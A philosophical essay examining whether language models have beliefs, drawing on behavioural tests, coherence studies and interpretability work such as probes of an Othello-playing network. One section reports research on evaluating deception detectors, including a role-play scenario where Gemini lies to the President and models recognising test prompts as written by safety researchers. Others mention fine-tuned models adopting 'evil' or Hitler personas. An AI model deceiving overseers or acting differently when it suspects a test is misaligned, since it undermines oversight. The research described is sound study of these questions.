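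He concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how a system produces it. Suppose Jones plays two chess grandmasters at once, black against one and white against the other, and uses each one's moves against the other. His moves are brilliant, but we can't judge his own ability from them. Likewise, if the machine makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of it first.

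Block thinks a system can be intelligent without working as we do. If Martians talked and traded with us and turned out to process information quite differently, he thinks it would be chauvinism to deny that they were intelligent. He claims only that some kinds of processing, such as looking up stored answers, rule out intelligence.

*Behaviorism and psychologism* rejects this conclusion. It argues that we should explain what is wrong with the machine by the nature of its linguistic behaviour, not of its inner processes. Block himself considers one apparent gap in that behaviour, the machine's inability to discuss this week's news, and replies that an intelligent Robinson Crusoe couldn't discuss it either.

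### Could anyone build it?

The obvious reply to Block is that the machine would be impossibly large. Suppose a person could type any of 1,000 sentences at each of 30 turns. There would then be 1,000³⁰ = 10⁹⁰ possible sequences of sentences. The observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms, so we couldn't store all the replies even at one atom each.

This doesn't refute Block if he is asking what intelligence is, because an imaginary machine is enough to show that behaving sensibly is different from being intelligent. But his machine is a much weaker objection to someone who treats behaviour only as *evidence* of what is inside, because we needn't worry that a real system is a machine nobody could build. If a system answers thousands of unfamiliar questions sensibly, it must be working out its answers from something far shorter than a list of every answer.

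The inner workings that produce a behaviour may still have little to do with belief. Block describes a program of about two hundred lines, written by Joseph Weizenbaum, that imitates a psychiatrist. It searches for key words, ranks "father" above "everybody", and returns a stock question about the highest-ranked word it finds. People who set out to test the program soon see through it, but Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private.

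Small tables are possible too. The pigeons that learned the mammograms had in effect memorised an answer for each picture, as their failure with new pictures showed. A language model might likewise have stored answers to common questions and work out only the rest. The size of the full table therefore supports an inference from success with new cases, but not from success with cases that training may have covered.

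### What the table lacks inside

Another reply accepts that Block's table isn't intelligent but denies that this counts against systems that work differently inside. Block says that his machine lacks the "richness" of processing that intelligence requires. He suggests that this richness may involve applying general principles of learning and problem solving, but admits that he can't say much more. On this reply, the table shows that good behaviour isn't enough by itself, but leaves open whether a system that also has richer processing has beliefs.

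Bennett can give the same reply. Block extends his example to a robot with a finite range of sensory inputs. Such a robot could get food in thousands of different ways, with a separate stored entry for each, and would seem to meet the unity condition. If its designers had put the entries in so that it would get food, it would be no coincidence that it had them all. But Bennett offered these only as necessary conditions, and he thinks our concepts of belief and desire probably also restrict how inputs can lead to outputs inside the system.

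This reply doesn't settle whether a system has beliefs when we can't examine its inner workings. If belief requires the right kind of inner workings, behaviour is evidence of belief only to the extent that it makes those workings more likely than the alternatives.

### Agents and devices

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, show how to calculate part of such a comparison from behaviour alone. They describe a system either as a device, by a rule that takes inputs to outputs, or as an agent, by a goal it pursues. Let A be the probability of the observed behaviour averaged over all the agent hypotheses, and D the same average over the device hypotheses. If we start out undecided between the two groups, Bayes' rule gives

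P(agent | behaviour) = A / (A + D).

In an invented example, a triangle moves on a grid, and at each step it can go north-east, north-west, south-east or south-west. Any of eight coloured squares might be its goal. We watch it make twelve moves, all north-east, straight to the red square. North-east was never the best move towards any of the other seven.

Suppose first that our only device hypothesis is that the triangle moves at random. The probability of these twelve moves is 4⁻¹², or about 6 in 100 million. If an agent's goal were red and it made the best move towards its goal with probability 0.9, it would make all twelve with probability 0.9¹² ≈ 0.28. We didn't know in advance which of the eight squares was its goal, so we divide by 8 and get about 0.035. The odds in favour of an agent are about 590,000 to 1.

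The random hypothesis gives the twelve moves a probability of 4⁻¹² = 2⁻²⁴, so describing them takes 24 bits, or 2 bits per move. In Dennett's terms, this is a full listing. Under the agent hypothesis, the same moves take about 4.8 bits, so there is a real pattern in them. But so far we have compared the agent hypothesis only with the full listing.

Let us add the device "always go north-east". To be fair, we should also add the other three directions, since we only thought of north-east after seeing the moves. We now have five device hypotheses, and we let each of the new ones go wrong one time in ten, like the agent. The moves also have a probability of 0.28 under the north-east device. Dividing by 5 gives D ≈ 0.056, and the probability of an agent falls to 0.035 / (0.035 + 0.056), or about 38%. The north-east device predicts the moves exactly as well as an agent that wants the red square,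 and comes out ahead only because it shares its prior probability with fewer alternatives.

We need to separate the goal from the direction, as we separated shirts from hangers, and more moves to the same square wouldn't do that. So we put the triangle back at its starting point, move the red square to the north-west and watch another twelve moves.

| Hypothesis | Chance of 12 moves north-east in the first run | Chance of 12 moves north-west in the second run |
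|---|---|---|
| Moves at random | 0.00000006 | 0.00000006 |
| Always goes north-east | 0.28 | 2 × 10⁻¹⁸ |
| Wants the red square | 0.28 | 0.28 |

If the triangle now goes north-west, the two runs together favour an agent by about 14 trillion to 1. If it goes north-east again, they favour a device even more strongly.

But someone could now suggest the device "go in whatever direction red lies", which also passes this test. If we put a wall in the way, they could add a rule about walls. Orseau and colleagues discuss a way to penalise such additions, which gives a hypothesis that takes ℓ bits to state a starting weight of 2^(−ℓ). A rule about walls that took 20 bits would make the device about a million times less likely at the outset. The agent hypothesis needs no extra rule, because a detour is the best way to reach red.

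Orseau and colleagues tested their method on a triangle moving around a grid with four coloured balloons. They defined a device as something whose next move depends only on its last move and on what is in front of it. When the triangle went straight to the magenta balloon, the method favoured an agent over a device by about 940 to 1. It also classed the triangle as an agent when it took an inefficient route to the blue balloon, using 66 steps where 36 would have been enough. It classed the triangle as a device when it ran in circles or turned at walls, although an observer might say that the triangle wanted to avoid the walls.

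The verdict also depends on which agents we consider. In one run, the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned towards another. Treating the triangle as a device explained this path far better than treating it as an agent with a fixed goal, but far worse than treating it as an agent that could change its goal. Orseau and colleagues accept this dependence and call the resulting probability subjective, because it reflects the observer's background knowledge and assumptions.

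Another difficulty is that any agent can also be described as a device that contains a planner and a goal. If we penalise descriptions only for their length, describing an agent this way adds at most a fixed penalty, however long we watch. Orseau and colleagues suggest penalising computing time as well, which reduces this problem. But describing the triangle as a device with a planner and a goal looks more like a mechanistic account of how it manages to be an agent than a rival to the claim that it is one.

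The calculation can't answer Block's objection either, because it uses only behaviour. It would presumably favour describing his robot as an agent, since "it does what gets it food" is a much shorter description than the table. The agents on the grid also know where everything is, so they never act on a false belief. A high score is therefore evidence that attributing a goal helps predict the behaviour, but it gives little evidence about whether the system has states that could be mistaken.

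### Which beliefs people choose to mention

Ying, Hillel and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Attribution as Mental Explanation*, used a grid puzzle in which the player could be mistaken. The player had to find keys, some of them hidden in boxes, to open coloured doors and reach a treasure chest. After watching the player move, 41 people ranked three statements about the player's beliefs by how likely they would be to use each one. The instructions didn't mention explanation.

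If the player walks to box 1, we could say that it thinks there is a blue key in box 1, or that it believes box 2 is empty. The second statement may be almost certainly true, but it seems a poor answer to what the player is thinking. The researchers compared three properties that might lead people to prefer one statement to another: how probable it was given the player's moves, how much a listener would learn from it, and how much the belief affected what the player did. They estimated the last by changing the belief in a model of the player and calculating how likely the same moves would then be.

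People's rankings correlated at 0.36 with probability, 0.43 with informativeness, and 0.81 with the difference the belief made. Probability and informativeness together reached 0.68, and all three together reached 0.82, barely more than the difference alone. People apparently prefer to mention beliefs that explain what the player did, much as McCarthy would ascribe no more beliefs than the behaviour requires.

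The result is less decisive than the figures suggest, because the model based on probability and informativeness often ranked the statements much as the causal one did. Ying and colleagues also assumed that the player, an animated character, had beliefs, and did not ask whether it really did. Their experiment shows which beliefs people mention once they treat something as having them.

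## The case for and against belief from what language models do

The strongest behavioural argument that language models have beliefs starts from the way a model uses a name it has just made up. The argument doesn't rely on the model talking as if it had beliefs, which is easy to get it to do. A model will say, for example, that it thinks a certain bridge is in Porto and, when somebody corrects it, that it was mistaken.

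### A name that nobody had used

The psychologist Alison Gopnik has compared language models to libraries and printing presses, which pass on what people have written but have no thoughts of their own. In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, Lederman and Mahowald (2024) call this view bibliotechnism. They defend it against one objection, then raise another that they find harder to answer.

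The first objection is that models write sentences nobody has written before. If a model is like a photocopier, its words can have only derivative meaning, just as a copied page refers to Shakespeare because the biographer who wrote the original did. It is then unclear how a new sentence could mean anything, since it has no original. Lederman and Mahowald imagine a program that replaces every name in a sentence with another name drawn at random from its data. Given "Shakespeare was born in 1564", it might print "Barack Obama was born in 1564", which is false but meaningful, because both the words and the structure that holds them together come from human writing. A program that drew single words at random could print the same sentence by luck, but they think the sentence would then mean no more than marks left by the wind in sand. Modern models seem to take from their data whatever makes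 sentences intelligible, since they nearly always write intelligible text and would presumably write gibberish if trained on it.

Newly invented names are harder to explain as copying. Lederman and Mahowald asked GPT-4 to pick a historical person, invent an unrelated name for that person, and give true facts without revealing who it was. GPT-4 described "Marion Starlight", who was born in the 18th century, wrote a famous pamphlet against the French monarchy, was involved in the Committee of Public Safety, and was executed during the Thermidorian Reaction. The name seems to refer to Robespierre, but presumably nobody in the training data had used it for him, so GPT-4 had no earlier use to copy.

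In their second example, a model draws a new picture out of keyboard characters, names parts of it, and describes the picture using those names, so even the thing named is new. They did not test whether models can do this, but assume it for the sake of argument.

A bibliotechnist could look for some other human source for the name's reference. The source might be the people whose feedback shaped the model, but Lederman and Mahowald expect that models without such training could do the task too. It might be the designers. A thermometer can show a temperature that nobody has ever thought about, because its makers meant its numbers as temperatures. *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* also appeals to design intentions. Lederman and Mahowald reply that two teams might build the same model, one as a chatbot and the other to measure how probable sentences are, and that it would be odd if only the first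 team's model produced meaningful text. The source might be the user, but a randomly generated prompt could contain the same request, and the answer would still seem to be about Robespierre. They find an appeal to the reader most promising, though a reader would understand the marks in the sand equally well.

Bibliotechnists can also point out that writers of novels, riddles and mathematical proofs often introduce a name and then use it for the same thing throughout. If a model can take over intelligibility from human writing, it might take over this practice too. "Marion Starlight" would then refer to whoever fits the description, and the words of the description would get their meaning from human writing in the ordinary way. Lederman and Mahowald could answer that such additions complicate bibliotechnism, and that "it intends the name to stand for Robespierre" is a short explanation that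 also predicts how the model would answer further questions, such as whether Marion Starlight lived to see Napoleon crowned.

### From a good explanation to a belief

Even if this is the best explanation, we need another premise to conclude that the model has beliefs and intentions. Lederman and Mahowald use interpretationism, the view that a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if its behaviour is well explained by the hypothesis that it has them and is rational. A good explanation, roughly, is simple and predicts accurately in a wide range of circumstances, including ones that haven't arisen. "The apple wants to reach the ground" is about as simple as explaining the apple's fall by gravity, but it predicts less accurately. Explaining why someone bought coffee by describing her cells is far more complicated than explaining it by what she wants, and any gain in accuracy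 is too small to make up for that.

They don't claim to show that interpretationism is true. Their argument applies to any reader who thinks it might be. Suppose she gives it a 30% chance, and thinks models are 40% likely to have beliefs if it is true and 10% likely if it is false. Her overall probability that models have beliefs is then 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.19. If the naming examples lead her to raise the 40% to 80%, it rises to 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.31. If she changes nothing else, such evidence can't raise it above 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.37, because most of her doubt is about what belief is, not what models do.

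Dennett sometimes treats being usefully predictable from the intentional stance as what makes something an agent. Christian List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, thinks many people will find that this makes agency depend too much on the observer. He instead treats the success of intentional explanation as *evidence* that a system really is an agent, just as a driving licence is evidence that someone can drive but isn't what makes them able to. Someone who thinks of belief as an inner state could also accept this premise. List concludes that we have good reasons to view many AI systems as agents with beliefs and desires.

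List doesn't extend this to thermostats and chess computers, because we can explain them at least as well without mentioning choices. But he adds that we could attribute choices to an AI system so complex that other explanations were practically infeasible. This is close to Anna's reason for attributing beliefs to the office assistant, and it has the same weakness, which is that other explanations may become feasible later. List's remarks on causal control make a better argument. If a system's behaviour varies systematically with its goals and representations, and no lower-level description identifies what makes the difference, then we learn something from the intentional explanation that even a complete list of the system's operations would not make clear.

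Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, were more cautious. They argued that language models have robust internal representations, but left it open whether models also have the stable dispositions to act that belief and desire require. Some evidence from game-theoretic settings was favourable, but they judged the evidence inconclusive overall. *AI Wellbeing* (2025), by Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini, is more confident about language agents, systems that use a language model to plan and act. On almost all the theories of belief and desire it surveys, such systems can have both. The two conclusions are compatible, because an agent does more than answer questions. On Robert Stalnaker's theory, for instance, to believe something is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to satisfy one's desires if that belief and one's others were true. We have few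 chances to observe such a disposition in a model that only chats.

### Prompts and pretence

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, also hold that a system has a belief to the extent that attributing it helps predict what the system does. But they think this standard is often much harder to apply to language models than to animals. To test a method of detecting deception, researchers need clear examples of a model trying to mislead someone, so they need to know what the model believes.

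With an animal, we can usually guess that it wants food, safety or a mate, and work out its beliefs from what it does. We don't know which drives, if any, a language model has, so we have to work out its goals and beliefs together. If the model only chats, we also can't check whether its actions contradict its words. And what it seems to believe changes with the prompt.

In one widely used test, the prompt tells the model that it is a secret service agent guarding classified documents under the White House. After an incident that only the agent knows about, the President asks whether the documents are secure. Gemini 2.5 Pro replied that they were, which the test counts as dishonest, but it also described the agent's rigid posture and the adrenaline in his veins, as a thriller writer might. When Smith and colleagues asked the Gemini models about prompts from this test, the models rated most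 kinds as much less likely to occur in real use than prompts from actual users. Gemini 2.5 Pro often guessed that an AI safety researcher had written them. When the researchers told models that they could stop role-playing, the models almost always went back to describing themselves as Google's.

In another experiment the researchers told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model. This time it was very hard to get Gemini to drop the claim, although convincing evidence that it couldn't be Qwen sometimes worked. Telling Gemini to *pretend* to be Qwen didn't have the same effect. Smith and colleagues think the plain statement changed what Gemini believed about itself, in which case it wasn't lying when it said it was Qwen.

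A belief that shifts with the prompt may therefore still be a belief. People also change their minds when someone tells them something, and a belief has to be open to evidence. A device that only repeated its prompt would treat "you are Qwen" and "pretend you are Qwen" alike, and would not change its answer when given evidence against the prompt. Still, one sentence seems to have outweighed whatever Gemini had learned about itself in training, which suggests that this belief, if it was one, had few connections with anything else.

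We can partly get around not knowing a model's goals by giving it a goal, for example by telling it what it will gain or lose by each choice. This works only if the model follows the instruction. Smith and colleagues suggest studying models that use software tools, whose actions could contradict their statements, but warn that realistic settings also allow many more explanations of apparent deception.

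### Do the answers fit together?

If a model has a belief about something, its answers to different questions about that thing should be consistent. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) tested nine models on three tasks, with 500 cases each. The models had to judge whether a patient had chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the game Werewolf was secretly the werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment would score higher.

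For each case they used 16 prompts. Three asked how likely something was, and the other 13 asked for a decision. Some of the decisions were bets that gained r points if the event happened and lost one point if it didn't. If p is the probability of the event, such a bet is worth taking when

p × r > 1 − p, or p > 1/(r + 1).

With r = 2, the model should bet whenever it assigns the event a probability above one-third. Other prompts gave this threshold directly or described a missed case as twice as bad as a false alarm.

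Smolin and Wilder then assumed that all of a model's answers about a case depend on one hidden number z between 0 and 1, its degree of belief. For each decision, they fitted the formula

ln[P(yes) / P(no)] = α + β × ln[z / (1 − z)],

where β measures how sharply the decision depends on z. Suppose that for the bet with r = 2 we get α = 1.39 and β = 2. The model then bets 20% of the time when z is 0.2, half the time when z is one-third, and 80% of the time when z is 0.5. If α = 6.93 and β = 10, those figures become about 0.1%, 50% and 99.9%, so the model almost always follows the rule. Stronger models came closer to this second pattern.

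The researchers estimated z from some of a model's answers and used it to predict the others. For the most capable models, the predictions ordered cases correctly about 80 to 95% of the time and accounted for 60 to 90% of the variation in the answers. Adding a second hidden number made no detectable difference. Weaker models were much less predictable, and their decisions often changed with the wording. For example, they tended to require a higher probability to say yes when the question was framed as a bet.

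This is good evidence that capable models meet one of the requirements for belief, since they use the same information for different goals. But a formula for kidney risk connected to a program that compares payoffs would do this perfectly, and nobody would say it believed anything about the patient. The range of cases is more impressive, because the link Smolin and Wilder fitted between z and decisions in two areas also predicted the most capable models' decisions in the third. They acknowledge that a sceptic could accept all this and still deny that it is evidence of belief.

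Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026), in *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, looked instead for outright contradictions. They asked each model 175 short questions, 20 times each, and had another language model sort the answers into positions that no single agent could sincerely hold together. If a fraction pₖ of the answers take position k, the spread of the answers is

H = −Σ pₖ ln pₖ,

and e^H is the effective number of positions. When all 20 answers agree, this number is 1. If they split 19 to 1 it is about 1.22, and if they split 10 to 10 it is 2.

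Models from Anthropic and OpenAI had an average H of 1.06, and their 20 answers were all compatible on 71% to 94% of the questions. Models that researchers had further trained on narrow sets of examples, mostly of bad behaviour, did worse, with an average H 0.10 to 0.85 higher. One, trained to write insecure code, gave five incompatible accounts of itself when asked who it was.

Graham and colleagues chose clear questions with either high stakes or an obviously desirable answer. Even a perfectly coherent agent may answer differently each time if a question is ambiguous or the agent doesn't care about the answer. For example, when earlier researchers made models choose which country's citizens to save, the models seemed to favour some nations. When another group added a neutral option, GPT-4o chose it every time.

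Choosing questions this way also limits what the good scores show, because developers train models to give desirable answers. A model could give the approved answer 20 times without believing it. Graham and colleagues do not claim to have shown that the leading models are coherent, and they cite less favourable results. Ajayi and colleagues found that models that prefer A to B often fail to prefer an improved version of A to B.

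Inconsistency also doesn't show that a model has no beliefs. People contradict themselves too, and Yamin and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* that someone can truthfully hold beliefs that don't form a consistent set of probabilities.

### Learning from people who have beliefs

A language model learns from text written by people, who have beliefs. In that text, people make assertions, change their minds, admit mistakes, and write stories about characters who act on what they think. A system that learned to continue such text would talk as if it had beliefs whether or not it had any. Suppose a model with beliefs would say "I was wrong about that" in 95% of suitable situations, and a model that only imitated believers would say it in 90%. The remark would then multiply the odds in favour of belief by 0.95/0.90, or about 1.06, so it is very weak evidence.

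This objection doesn't apply to pigeons, because they don't learn from records of how believers behave. The birds in the breast cancer experiment learned by being rewarded with food pellets. If a pigeon had begun to use the difference between the slides for some new purpose, we could not have explained this as imitation of a believer, though we would still have had to rule out simpler cues, such as crowded cells. With a language model we also have to rule out imitation, and the text it learned from may include examples of almost any behaviour we might test for.

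Children also learn to say "I think" from other people. But they reach for things, search for them and hide them, so we have evidence about their beliefs that doesn't depend on what they have learned to say.

One reply is that imitating believers well might require beliefs. List cites an argument by Levinstein and Herrmann that a system trained only to predict text could benefit from an accurate map of the world, as people do when they need to get somewhere. This answers the objection that training on text rules out belief, but it doesn't make belief-like talk better evidence of belief, because we would expect the same talk from a system that had found another way to predict text. Levinstein and Herrmann think the question of whether these systems have beliefs is largely empirical.

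The objection applies to some kinds of behaviour more than others. A model's statements about itself are the weakest evidence. The model trained on insecure code, for example, once told Graham and colleagues that it was specifically designed to help write romance. Using a new name consistently is somewhat better evidence, though people do this in the training text too. Decisions about particular patients, or in games with varying payoffs, are better still, because a system that has learned from human writing how people talk about bets still has to work out whether to take a particular bet.

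### Who would the believer be?

So far "the model" has been a convenient name for whatever might have the beliefs, but there are several candidates, because one network can take part in thousands of conversations at once and play a different character in each. Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, compare several of them, including the network itself, the network as it runs in a single conversation, and the persona, a stable character that the network can adopt. The computer is a poor candidate because a conversation can move from one server to another, and a server can handle many conversations at once.

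The Marion Starlight example can't show that the network has a belief about whom the name stands for. If we asked about Marion Starlight in a new conversation, nothing would lead the network to mention Robespierre. If there was such a belief, it belonged to the original conversation, or to the character speaking in it. But the information that Robespierre was executed is available in every conversation, so a belief about his death could belong to the network.

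The choice of believer also affects how we interpret the other evidence.

| Behaviour | If the network is the believer | If each conversation is a believer | If the character is the believer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini says it is Qwen in one conversation and Gemini in another | It contradicts itself | Two believers disagree | Two characters disagree, or one has been misinformed |
| A model gives five incompatible accounts of itself in 20 samples | One believer is incoherent | Twenty believers disagree, and each may be coherent | There are several characters, or no stable one |
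| Gemini drops the secret agent role when told to stop | It was probably pretending | It was pretending, or it changed its mind | One character has replaced another |

Beckmann and Butlin report that Goldstein and Lederman (2025) apply interpretationism to this question and conclude that no single set of beliefs and desires predicts a whole network's behaviour well enough. This means giving up the claim that the network has beliefs, but not the claim that something does.

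Each of the 20 samples that Graham and colleagues compared was a new conversation, so if each conversation is a separate believer, the contradictions they counted are disagreements between believers. We would then have to look for contradictions within one conversation. *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs* (2026) does this with a version of twenty questions, in which a model must secretly choose an object, keep to its choice, and answer yes-or-no questions about it. But a model could avoid contradicting itself without having chosen anything, by making each answer fit the earlier ones.

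The same could be true of Marion Starlight. To find out, we could stop GPT-4 after its first sentence about her and have it continue from there 20 times. If it had already settled on Robespierre, nearly all the continuations should describe him. If they described several different people, it would be hard to argue that GPT-4 meant Robespierre when it wrote that sentence.

Smolin and Wilder tried something similar with two models. They had each model reason about a case five separate times without giving a probability, then asked for a probability five times after each piece of reasoning. With 30 cases in each area, this produced 750 answers per model per area. Typically, about half the variation in the answers to a given case depended on which piece of reasoning came before. Probabilities given after one piece of reasoning still helped predict decisions made after another, but usually less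 well than they predicted decisions made after the same one. So what we would call the model's belief is partly shared across its conversations and partly specific to each.

Personas could explain why a network behaves consistently across conversations when it plays the same character. Beckmann and Butlin take this possibility seriously, partly because narrow training on insecure code can produce what they describe as a broadly coherent "evil" character. Graham and colleagues found much less coherence in models of this kind. One had been trained on harmless facts that together matched Hitler's biography, and earlier researchers reported that it adopted a Hitler persona. But it was as likely to answer "Hitler" when a user asked "Who am I?" as when the user asked "Who are you?". This looks more like a tendency to mention Hitler than a character who believes he is Hitler.

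The philosopher Jonathan Birch denies that any single believer lasts through a conversation with a chatbot. A network runs once for each word or piece of a word it produces, and Beckmann and Butlin report that Birch (2025) argues too little connects one run with the next for a mind to persist. The runs share only the transcript and the weights. He calls the character we seem to be talking to a "persisting interlocutor illusion". If he is right, this is a strong objection to List's inference, because treating a chatbot as one agent throughout a conversation is very useful even though no such agent exists. List says that the high-level system the computer implements is what has agency, but this leaves open whether that system lasts for one run, one conversation or longer.

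Beckmann and Butlin reply that the runs share much more than a transcript. The network stores intermediate results for each earlier word and uses them to produce the next word. In one version of Llama 3, there are 8 × 80 × 100 = 64,000 such links to the previous 100 words. But they explain that when a conversation moves to another server, the network usually recomputes these results from the transcript, with almost exactly the same values. The transcript and the weights are therefore enough to determine the stored results, so Birch could accept their account of the links and still maintain that nothing further connects the runs.

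## Evidence from inside trained networks

Behaviour alone doesn't show whether a language model has beliefs or only imitates people who have them. But researchers can also record every number a trained network computes, change any of them, and run the network again from the same starting point, which they can't do with a dog. This lets them look for a state that does what a belief would do.

### Reading a state, then changing it

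Suppose we suspect that the office assistant, the language model that books meeting rooms, has an internal state that stands for Room 4's being free. We can start by training a probe. We give the assistant a few hundred messages, half of which imply that Room 4 is free and half that it is taken, and record its internal activity after each one as a list of numbers x. The simplest probe computes

s = w · x + b

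and answers "free" when s is positive. Training adjusts w and b until the answers are right as often as possible. If no probe beats guessing, the information is either missing or stored in a form that this kind of probe can't read.

A probe can fit a few hundred training messages by luck, because a network may produce 5,000 numbers for each message and the probe can combine them in many ways. We therefore test it on new messages, including some about free rooms that lack cues from the training messages, such as the word "available". We can also train a second probe on a network with random weights. If the second probe does nearly as well, the information was easy to recover from the words themselves, and the assistant's training added little.

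A probe that passes all these tests still shows only that the information is present in the network. Millière and Buckner imagine throwing block letters into a pond. With the right equipment, we might work out from the ripples which word the letters spelled, but the pond doesn't use this information and doesn't represent the word.

The last step is to intervene. We leave the message unchanged, edit the network's activity so that the probe's output switches from "free" to "taken", and let the network continue. If the assistant now asks for another room, the network was using the information. We need to predict the new behaviour before making the edit, because a clumsy edit could disrupt the network and change its behaviour in many ways. Disruption might stop the assistant booking Room 4, but it is unlikely to make it do exactly what would be sensible if Room 4 were taken.

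### A network that learned Othello from lists of moves

In the best-known experiment of this kind, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022, *Emergent World Representations*) trained a small language model to predict the next move in the board game Othello. Two players place black and white discs on a 64-square board. Each move must trap one or more of the opponent's discs in a line between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. The training data listed only the squares on which the players had placed their discs, with no board, colours or rules. To tell from such a list which moves are legal, one has to work out all the colour changes so far.

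The researchers trained one version of the network on 20 million games of random legal moves, and another on most of a collection of about 140,000 championship games. They then trained probes to classify each square as empty, black or white. Always choosing "empty" would give an error rate of about 47%. The table gives the error rates for each kind of probe at the layer where it did best.

| Network | Top prediction is an illegal move | Errors of a linear probe | Errors of a two-layer probe |
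|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 93.29% | 26.7% | 25.4% |
| Trained on championship games | 5.17% | 23.6% | 9.4% |
| Trained on random games | 0.01% | 20.4% | 1.7% |

The network had not simply memorised games. Li and colleagues trained another copy without any game that began with C5, one of the four possible opening moves. It still chose an illegal move only 0.02% of the time in games it had never seen.

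A linear probe, which only computes a weighted sum of a network's activations, did little better on the trained networks than on the untrained one. Li and colleagues concluded that the network's representation of the board was essentially nonlinear. But Nanda and colleagues found, in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023), that a linear probe can read the board well if it classifies discs by whether they belong to the player about to move, instead of by colour.

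The first linear probes failed because they were trained to detect a disc's colour rather than which player it belonged to. Let m be 1 if the disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent, and let t be 1 if Black is about to move and −1 if White is. The disc is black when m and t are equal. A linear probe given only m and t would compute am + bt + c, which would have to be positive for black discs and negative for white ones. The two black cases require a + b + c > 0 and −a − b + c > 0, which together imply that c is positive. The two white cases require a − b + c < 0 and −a + b + c < 0, which imply that c is negative. So no such probe can tell black from white, even though m and t determine the colour.

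One can also guess a disc's colour fairly often without working out any flips. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) therefore compares the probes with summaries of the move list that ignore flips. The fullest summary describes the board as it would look if no disc ever changed colour. By this stricter standard, the evidence that the network tracks the board is strongest for "mine" and "theirs".

To find out whether the network uses this information, Li and colleagues edited it. They changed the activity x in small steps,

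new x = x − α · ∂L/∂x,

where L measures how far the probe's report is from the board they wanted and α sets the size of the step. This is the same kind of rule that training uses, but it changes the network's activity and leaves the weights alone. They had to repeat the edit in each of the later layers, because those layers also draw on unedited activity and tended to restore the original colour.

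They did this for 1,000 positions that could arise in legal play and 1,000 that could not. If the edited board allowed, say, eight legal moves, they took the network's top eight predictions and counted the illegal moves among them plus the legal moves missing from them. For the possible positions, the network's predictions before the edit contained an average of 2.68 errors when scored against the edited board, and the edit reduced this to 0.12. For the impossible positions, the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06.

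The impossible positions provide the stronger evidence. No sequence of moves leads to such a board, so the network can't have learned from its training data which moves usually follow it. It still predicted the moves that would be legal there. The network apparently uses the edited state in a procedure that works for boards in general.

This state represents something outside the network and guides the network's output. It can also be wrong, at least when someone edits it and perhaps even without editing. A player with no legal move has to pass, but the move list doesn't mark passes, so the network might represent the wrong player as next and swap "mine" and "theirs" across the board. *How High Is 0.6?* reports that the network predicts a legal move in 99.94% of positions overall, but in 98.67% of those just after a pass. It would be worth checking whether a reversed board causes the extra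 errors. Still, the state is a poor candidate for a belief because the network uses it only to predict moves.

### Many local rules

Researchers who later tried to trace how the network works out the state of the board found many separate rules, each covering a small part of the board. One such rule might apply only to discs trapped between A4 and D4, whereas a person learns a single rule that covers every line. The researchers couldn't exclude the possibility that the network also contains a single compact procedure, but their best guess was that it has only the collection of rules.

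Li and colleagues could still be right even though the network uses local rules. The rules could lead directly from the list of moves to a prediction, in which case it would be a mistake to say that the network represents the board. Or they could produce the state that stands for the board, which other parts of the network then use. The evidence mostly favours the second possibility. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) describes a network that first updates its record of the board and then uses it to predict legal moves. The editing experiments would also be hard to explain if the rules bypassed that record.

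Both possibilities can also be true at once. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) points out that a network can contain a model of the board and still rely on brittle shortcuts for some predictions, so the model explains only part of its behaviour. A network that learns separate rules may also have learned well. One commenter on *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* suggests that such rules may be close to the best method available to a network built this way, since repeating a general rule for every place where it applies might be no more efficient than having a separate rule for each.

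The many rules inside the Othello network might appeal to someone who accepts Bennett's unity condition, which calls for one pattern of behaviour and many mechanisms, but the network doesn't meet that condition. A short program can take a list of moves and print the legal replies, so one non-intentional description covers everything the network does, as with subtraction. The number of rules therefore neither counts against representation nor supports belief.

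A more serious worry is that the rules might not combine into one consistent representation of the board. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes two senses in which a network can have a "world model". A network has one in the weak sense if researchers can decode the state of the world from its activity. The strong sense also requires the model to be coherent, affect what the network does, and support generalisation to new situations. For instance, a coherent model of Othello should lead to the same predictions after any two move sequences that lead to the same board with the same player to move.

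A network trained on random games passed tests of coherence published in 2024, and one trained on championship games failed them. This is probably because experts avoid most legal positions, so a network trained on their games can succeed with rules that would conflict in other positions. *Agentic Large Language Models* concludes that the evidence mostly supports the claim that language models have world models in the weak sense, and in the strong sense only where the training data are dense enough.

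Networks can also represent more than the present position. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues report in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* that the chess engine Leela Chess Zero represents good future moves, and that in some positions its choice of move depends on these representations. This is closer to a belief about what will happen than anything in the Othello network, though it concerns only chess.

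We also shouldn't infer too much about a network's abilities from what it represents. After Li and colleagues' experiment, the computer scientist Andrew Ng wrote that language models build world models, and cautiously credited them with some understanding. *Map Users and Mapmakers* (2026) accepts this if "understanding" means using the representation researchers found. But using one representation well doesn't show that a system can build another. The Othello network learned to represent the board from millions of games, and nothing in the experiment suggests that it could learn a new game from a few examples.

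### Looking for truth inside a language model

An Othello probe only has to cover 64 squares, but a language model can deal with any subject, so we would like one probe that works for all of its beliefs. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, look for an internal representation of truth, meaning a mechanism that marks sentences as true or false and whose marks help determine what the model writes. They think we have to look inside the model because the usual behavioural methods work badly. We can find out whether a person thinks rain is more likely than snow by offering her a dollar for picking correctly, but we can't pay a language model, and money might not influence its answer even if we could.

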